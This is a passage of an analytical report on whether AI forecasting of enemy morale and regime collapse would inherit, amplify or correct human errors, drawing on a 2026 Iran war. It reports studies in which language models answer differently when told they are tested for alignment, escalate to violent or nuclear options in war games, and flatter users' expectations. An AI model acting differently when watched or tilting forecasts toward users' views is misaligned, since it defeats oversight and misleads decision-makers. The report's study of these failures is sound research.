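The headline combines the first and third groups, although a commander who expects deep change may not expect to lose. Of those who foresaw collapse, 91% also said Iran would emerge stronger. About four of the 122 respondents therefore foresaw collapse without recovery, which is very different from the headline finding.

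Ynet attributes the contradiction to the Shia tradition of seeing suffering as a source of strength. This may be right, but a language model asked to write as a Guard commander would probably use that tradition's vocabulary whatever the real man believed. All 122 profiles produced the answer that killing Khamenei had failed to achieve its purpose. Real commanders might say so unanimously in public, so the answers may reproduce the official line instead of the private opinions an intelligence service would want. Ynet concedes that the simulation cannot show whether the commanders' defiance is resilience or denial.

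No survey of Guard commanders exists to compare with these answers, and commanders who spoke freely to a foreign interviewer would risk their lives. Later events will not settle the matter either, because the figures describe what commanders believed. Even if the regime lasts for decades, 47 of the real commanders might have expected collapse in 2026. Only evidence of their beliefs, such as private letters, recordings or interviews after the war, could confirm the figures.

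AskIt's earlier work on Iran came closer to a testable claim. Three days before the war, Ynet's *The Ayatollah's shadow* reported on a simulation of the same number of commanders, in which about two-thirds wanted a military man to succeed Ali Khamenei. Far fewer chose his son, who succeeded him. This does not refute the simulation, because it asked whom the commanders preferred, and the clerics made the formal choice. But if the anonymous analyst cited above is right that pressure from the Guard drove the appointment, the simulation misjudged the Guard. Neal Tzur, AskIt's chief technology officer, called the exercise "science communication" and said the company's commercial product was for marketing.

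AskIt could test its method on people researchers can reach, for example by simulating a few hundred serving officers in a friendly army, recording the answers and then surveying the real officers. Poor results would be a strong reason not to use the method, though good results would not prove that it works on Iranians, since models know less about them.

### What one war can show

These forecasters answered different questions at different times. The National Intelligence Council wrote before the first strike, while RAND's system made its forecast after the regime had survived for ten weeks. Comparing their scores would partly measure how much of the war had passed before each forecast.

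| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Position on 7 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, February | New government as a result of war | Not likely | Had not happened |
| Polymarket, 28 February | Regime falls, apparently by the end of June | 41% | Did not happen |
| Polymarket, 28 February | Regime collapses by the end of 2027 | 55% | Open |
| Five language models, 28 February | Internal rebel army | About 50% on average | Li and colleagues' coding unpublished |
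| RAND's AI system, May | Collapse or replacement by the end of 2026 | 20% | Open until 31 December |
| AskIt's simulated commanders | None, since the answers describe beliefs | 38.5% foresaw collapse | Nothing to check |

Even forecasters who answered the same question on the same day would be hard to rank. Suppose one gives a government a 20% chance of falling in a war and another gives it 5%. If the government survives, the result favours the second forecaster by only 95 to 80, the ratio of the chances they gave to survival. They would have to disagree in this way about 18 wars, with the government surviving every time, before the evidence favoured the second by 20 to 1.

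Asking many questions about one war does not solve this. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, as in the earlier example, Li and colleagues' 42 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones.

Scores also depend on luck with deadlines. Around 9 March the anonymous analyst gave a 15–18% chance of a ceasefire by the end of the month, while Polymarket's price was 41%. The ceasefire came eight days after the deadline, so the analyst scored about 0.03 and the market 0.17 (lower is better). If it had come in March, the scores would have been about 0.70 and 0.35, with the market ahead.

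A single case is more useful for finding faults in a method. The Iran war showed that later news can leak into a test that researchers designed to exclude it, and that a headline about collapse can rest on answers that mostly predict recovery. A single case can also count heavily against an extreme forecast. Anyone who was 95% sure in February that killing Khamenei would bring down the government within months has a Brier score of 0.90 for that forecast.

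The ranking of the open forecasts could still change. If the regime survives until 31 December and then falls to new strikes in early 2027, RAND's 20% will score well, and traders will have been wrong to cut their estimate to 13% in June.

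## Would AI inherit, amplify or correct the errors?

RAND's system and Polymarket's traders gave different odds on the survival of Iran's government, but one outcome cannot show which mistakes each tends to make. This section therefore takes the eight errors that recur in human forecasts and considers whether a language model would inherit each one from its training text, amplify it by making it stronger or more widespread, or correct it. The evidence is uneven, partly because most experiments with language models in military settings tested something other than forecasting.

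### Choosing actions and judging morale

In most of these experiments, a model plays a government or a commander and chooses what to do. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a design that Rivera and colleagues introduced in 2024. A single model played all eight countries in each simulation of a 14-day crisis. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025, and that stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

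A model's choices also depend on the country it represents. Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and told them which state they were playing. The models were most aggressive as the United States or Britain. Models differ from one another too. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with three models. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90.

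Users can change these tendencies easily. Elbaum and Panter reran the 14-day game with a small model, Mistral 7B, whose average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. Telling the model in fewer than 50 words to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such systems are premature. But they ran each version only ten times on one model, and someone who wanted a more warlike answer could presumably get one with a different instruction.

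Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. Each of 32 scenarios set five factors to low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Every model rated every scenario ten times, with and without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, but adding it made civilian casualties the largest influence for 12.

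None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict if an enemy would keep fighting. Chupilkin supplied the probability of success and the state of domestic support as facts, so the models did not have to estimate either. A model could be reckless in a war game and still forecast well. The results do show that a model may answer differently in an official test than in daily use. This is easier to detect with forecasts, because an agency can score the same model with and without any mention of a test.

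The closest evidence on judging morale comes from the Iran war. Li and colleagues asked five models about unrest, a possible rebel army and the new leadership.

### Counting what is easy to count

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, expects AI to make this error worse. Rankings such as Global Firepower, which covers 145 militaries, use figures on equipment, money and geography, but no such figures exist for will or pride in one's unit. Leaders who rely on AI may therefore give even more weight to what they can count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, draws a similar lesson from Vietnam, where American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors. In one later study, only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was a good measure of success.

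Including will in a model does not solve the problem if nobody knows what value to give it. In 1985 the analyst Joshua Epstein built a combat model because, as Gallitelli quotes him, a "simple beans count" missed too much. He listed willingness to endure losses among the factors that mattered, but his casualty forecast for the 1991 Gulf War was still far too high.

Language models can read letters, interrogations and interviews, which the Pentagon's computers in the 1960s could not. This could help correct the human preference for what is easy to measure. But Li and colleagues' models did better on energy and shipping than on Iran's politics and leadership. This suggests that models may share the preference, though the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only 16 questions.

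### Mirror imaging and stereotypes

Models probably inherit this error. In Nemkova's test, the older models in effect labelled whole countries as violent or calm, and Jensen and colleagues found that a country's name alone could make a model more aggressive. A model learns about a closed society mostly from what outsiders write about it and what its government publishes, so it can easily repeat foreign stereotypes or the image the government wants to project.

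The language of the question also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether asking in Japanese makes models more restrained, and cites earlier work in which models gave different value judgements in Arabic than in English. It also notes that Payne's 2026 nuclear simulations, in which all three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, were entirely in English. These studies concern choices and values, but an analyst could test morale forecasts in the same way. If a model gives an army a 40% chance of holding when asked in English and 70% when asked in Russian, at least one answer reflects something other than the facts.

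Models could correct some mirror imaging because they can read far more languages than the staff of most intelligence offices. This would help most in countries where people write freely, and least where the press repeats the government's line.

### Repeating the last lesson

Li and colleagues say their models avoided this error. In June 2025 Iran had responded weakly to American strikes, and the war ended after 12 days. When the researchers asked on 28 February 2026 whether the new strikes would grow into a broader campaign, the models gave probabilities of 65–85%, and the campaign did broaden. Claude's explanation was that Iran's leadership had been "liberated from its fear of total war" by surviving the earlier attack.

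This is weaker evidence than it seems. The news the researchers gave Claude included a Responsible Statecraft article making the same argument in almost the same words, so the model may have repeated a commentator who turned out to be right. The news file for that date also contained some reports published later.

Models can still help by listing more precedents than an analyst would remember. Gallitelli describes a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which a model could search for comparable cases in minutes. Someone has to decide which cases are comparable, and a model trained on far more text about Vietnam than about obscure wars may favour the same famous examples as people do.

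### Trusting interested sources

The Iran test is a clear example of models inheriting this error. On 27 February the news included Omani mediators' reports of "significant progress" in talks between Washington and Tehran. Mediators have an interest in sounding hopeful, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave these reports much weight. Judging by the models' scores, GPT-5.4 put the chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over force at 60% and Gemini put it at 65%, while Claude put it at 36%. The strikes began the next day.

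Gemini made a similar mistake about Britain. After reading calls from opposition politicians to join the war, it gave a 65% chance that Britain would become directly involved. Claude gave 18%, pointing out that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes and had no warships in the Gulf.

The models seem to have been better at discounting open threats than quiet optimism. Iranian officials were promising retaliation without limits, but the models gave only a 12–25% chance that Iran would favour indiscriminate bombing over attacks on American bases.

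An adversary could exploit this weakness by planting information. Li and colleagues removed articles with matching headlines but kept differently titled reports of the same event, to imitate the raw flow of news. A false story of mass desertion that ten outlets ran under ten different headlines would appear ten times in such a collection. Karkar and Chopra had already found that headlines could reverse a correct forecast. No experiment has yet measured how much planted reports shift a forecast of an army's collapse, but AI could plausibly amplify the error this way.

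### Mistaking misery for readiness to stop

The models' reasoning here was better than some of their probability estimates. They did not assume that the government would collapse or stop fighting after the supreme leader's death, and several predicted that a new leader would need to look strong. Claude also allowed for a surge of national feeling. But the models put the chance of a rebel army at roughly even, which seems high because the National Intelligence Council had seen no opposition capable of taking over.

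AI could correct the tendency to overweight vivid reports by applying base rates consistently. An analyst who hears a moving account of hungry soldiers may forget that hungry armies often fight on. An AI system can start every forecast from the same base rate and adjust it for each report by the same rule. It would still need to know how often such reports come from armies that keep fighting, and nobody has compiled those figures.

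### Pleasing superiors

A model has no career to protect, so a minister cannot punish it for bad news. But models tend to agree with their users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) sets out a way to measure it:

1. Ask the model for a probability without mentioning anyone's opinion.
2. Ask again, adding that some other person expects the event.
3. Ask again, adding that the user expects it.
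4. Compare the answers by the change in log odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement.

Suppose a model gives an allied army a 30% chance of holding, but 50% when the user says the army will hold. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1, an increase of 0.85 in log odds. An agency could measure this shift on its own questions about morale in an afternoon.

Elbaum and Panter's result shows why the wording of questions put to a model needs checking. A staff officer who wants a reassuring estimate can reword the question until the model gives one, and the minister sees only the last answer. Without the model, the officer would have to persuade a colleague, who might object. The model's lack of ambition becomes an advantage if someone with no stake in the answer fixes the wording beforehand and keeps every result. The effect of AI on this error therefore depends mainly on who asks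 the questions.

### Leaving out one's own side

A model can easily write many conditional forecasts. Three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether foreign money, air support and maintenance contractors each continue, produce eight combinations to forecast. Few human teams would write and update eight forecasts every week, but a model could.

The answers also allow a check. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that support will continue, an 80% chance that the army holds if it does and a 30% chance if it does not. The overall chance of holding must then be

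(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.60

If the model gives 75% when asked directly, at least one of its figures is wrong. Forecasts that pass this check could still be inaccurate. Researchers have mostly scored unconditional forecasts, so the case that AI would correct errors here is good in principle but untested.

### Overconfidence

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 568 Metaculus questions that had closed between 2019 and 2025. All three overstated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Friedman found the same tendency among military officers and officials.

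Spiro also offers the most direct evidence that AI inherits human errors. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters overstated the chance of geopolitical events by 6.8 points and the models by 7.4. Across five subjects, the human and machine errors correlated at 0.87, probably because the models had learned from the same news and commentary as the people. But five subjects is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

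Newer systems have largely overcome overconfidence on general questions, since the best bots of 2026 matched professional forecasters. Of the eight errors, this one has the strongest evidence of correction. Developers can measure a system's past errors and adjust its future forecasts, which human experts rarely let anyone do with theirs. Correcting forecasts of morale is harder, because a developer would need many scored forecasts about armies to know which adjustment to make.

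### Ten estimates from one source

Governments often protect themselves against error by asking several offices. This works only if the offices make different mistakes. Suppose ten offices each estimate the chance that an army will hold, and each estimate has a typical error of 20 points. If *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

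20 × √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*)

| Estimates averaged | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 17.9 |

With a correlation of 0.8, combining estimates from ten offices is barely more accurate than relying on one, and even a hundred offices could not bring the error below about 18. A minister who saw ten similar estimates would still feel more confident.

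Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That figure overstates how much the models share a bias, because some of the correlation comes from shared uncertainty about the event. For example, if two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors match perfectly, although neither has made a mistake.

Questions about fixed quantities avoid that problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar numbers. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. At a correlation of 0.65, averaging ten estimates would still leave an error of 16.6 points. More accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to make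 the same mistakes as each other.

Human forecasters share errors too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases that research teams sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, whereas combining unbiased forecasts with independent errors would have cut the error by 97%. The analysts who misjudged Ukraine also came largely from one small circle. AI therefore threatens diversity of judgment only if an office's forecasts were more diverse before it adopted AI.

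Separate forecasters could easily lose the independence they have. Drinkall's list of defence contracts shows that in June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build systems for planning and related work. If the army, the intelligence agencies and an allied government all consult these companies' models, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it appears. Financial markets may already show a similar effect. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research finding that trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which would be consistent with many traders relying on the same models.

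Spiro looked for such an effect among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. Their forecasts did not move towards the models' answers by more than events could explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled.

### Officials who defer to machines

A wrong forecast does more harm if officials accept it without question. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this tendency, known as automation bias, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people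 of similar age and education from nine countries.

In the easier rounds, when the AI contradicted them, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these trials. Rejecting correct advice was therefore the more common error, and it can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

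Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but the experiment cannot prove it because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had spread. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, although the difference in caution remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

The result may not carry over to morale, because an official cannot check a 63% chance that a garrison will hold the way a cadet could check an aircraft's wings against a guide. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Experts doing realistic tasks showed little or none, but most of the studies that found it involved predictions, which are hard to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected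 fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Labels can also lead people to trust a system too much. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. A system that has forecast elections and oil prices well could gain the same trust on morale, where it has no record.

### When a forecast changes the war

A forecast of collapse may encourage someone to cause one. Suppose a government values the collapse of its neighbour's army at 100 and would lose 60 if it attacked and the army held. At a 30% chance of collapse, an attack is worth

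(0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 60) = −12

At 50% the gamble is worth +20. An error of 20 points, typical in the earlier example, would be enough to make a bad gamble look attractive. Chupilkin's experiment suggests that a second AI system advising on the decision might not notice the error, because the probability of success usually had the largest effect on a model's willingness to start a war.

A ruler who sees such a forecast about his own country may purge officers or arrest protesters before anything happens. Allies may stop sending weapons. If soldiers hear the forecast, some may leave earlier than they would have, and when each soldier's decision depends on how many others have left, a few early departures can set off many more.

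A forecast that defenders will collapse can help cause the collapse. Human estimates carry this risk too because they can leak, as the forecast that Kyiv would fall in 72 hours did from a closed briefing. AI adds to the risk because anyone can ask a public model the same question on the same day. An aggressor and the victim's allies might both read that the defenders are weak, so that one side attacks just as the other gives up. A forecast can also prevent a collapse by persuading allies to help. In either case, the forecast's accuracy is hard to judge because the forecast affected the result.

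Secrecy reduces these dangers but also stops outsiders from checking the record. One compromise is to publish the forecasts after the event, with the dates the system made them. Conditional forecasts also help, because an ally can learn from "likely to collapse without air support" what to supply. An attacker can learn from the same forecast what to destroy, so conditional forecasts need protection as well.

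### The case for and the case against

The best argument for using AI is how badly humans have judged their own wars. Renic, who opposes relying on AI in decisions to go to war, accepts that leaders have routinely overestimated their chances and sometimes fought out of revenge or fear. A machine has no grievances and can apply the same base rate consistently. It can also revise a forecast every morning, which would have mattered in August 2021, when official estimates of when Kabul would fall lagged behind the surrenders. Its forecasts also leave a record that anyone with access can score.

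Renic replies that will, luck and pride in one's unit cannot be expressed as percentages, and that success means something different in every war. This is a strong objection to asking a machine whether a war is worth fighting. It is a weaker objection to asking a narrow question, such as whether an army will still hold its capital on a given date, because the percentage then describes the chance of an event rather than anyone's courage.

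Renic's example of Libya is harder to answer. An AI system in 2011 would surely have predicted, correctly, that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country then fell apart. An accurate forecast of an enemy's collapse can make a policy look wise when nobody has asked what will happen afterward. Officials neglected that question in 2011 without AI, but a precise forecast of military victory may make it easier to neglect.

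Gallitelli objects that predictions based on past wars cannot account for an enemy who does something new. Human analysts also learn from past wars, so this is a stronger argument against certainty than against using machines. A system trained on earlier collapses should therefore rarely give a probability near 0% or 100% when forecasting months ahead.

Elbaum and Panter argue that governments will use these models anyway, so researchers should focus on making them safer. They are probably right about adoption, since the contracts already exist. Adoption makes testing urgent, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are good. The case for using AI is currently much stronger for repetitive work that can be checked than for questions that depend on what frightened soldiers conceal from one another.

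The table gives a verdict for each error. The ratings of the evidence refer to forecasts of morale, which few studies have tested directly.

| Error | Most likely effect of AI | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting what is easy to count | Inheritance | Models did better on energy than on leadership | Weak |
| Mirror imaging and stereotypes | Inheritance, with some correction from reading more languages | Answers vary with the country named and the language used | Moderate for inheritance, weak for correction |
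| Repeating the last lesson | Some correction | Models rejected the precedent of June 2025, perhaps by copying a commentator | Weak |
| Trusting interested sources | Inheritance, and amplification if an adversary plants reports | Models believed hopeful mediators | Moderate for inheritance, untested for planted reports |
| Mistaking misery for readiness to stop | Some correction | Models weighed national feeling but gave even odds on a rebel army | Weak |
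| Pleasing superiors | Amplification if an interested person words the question, correction if not | Models tend to agree with users but have no careers | Moderate in other fields, untested on morale |
| Leaving out one's own side | Correction | Many conditional forecasts cost little | Untested |
| Overconfidence | Correction in the forecasts, amplification if officials trust them too much or offices share a model | The best bots match professionals, but models share errors | Strong on general questions, weak on morale |
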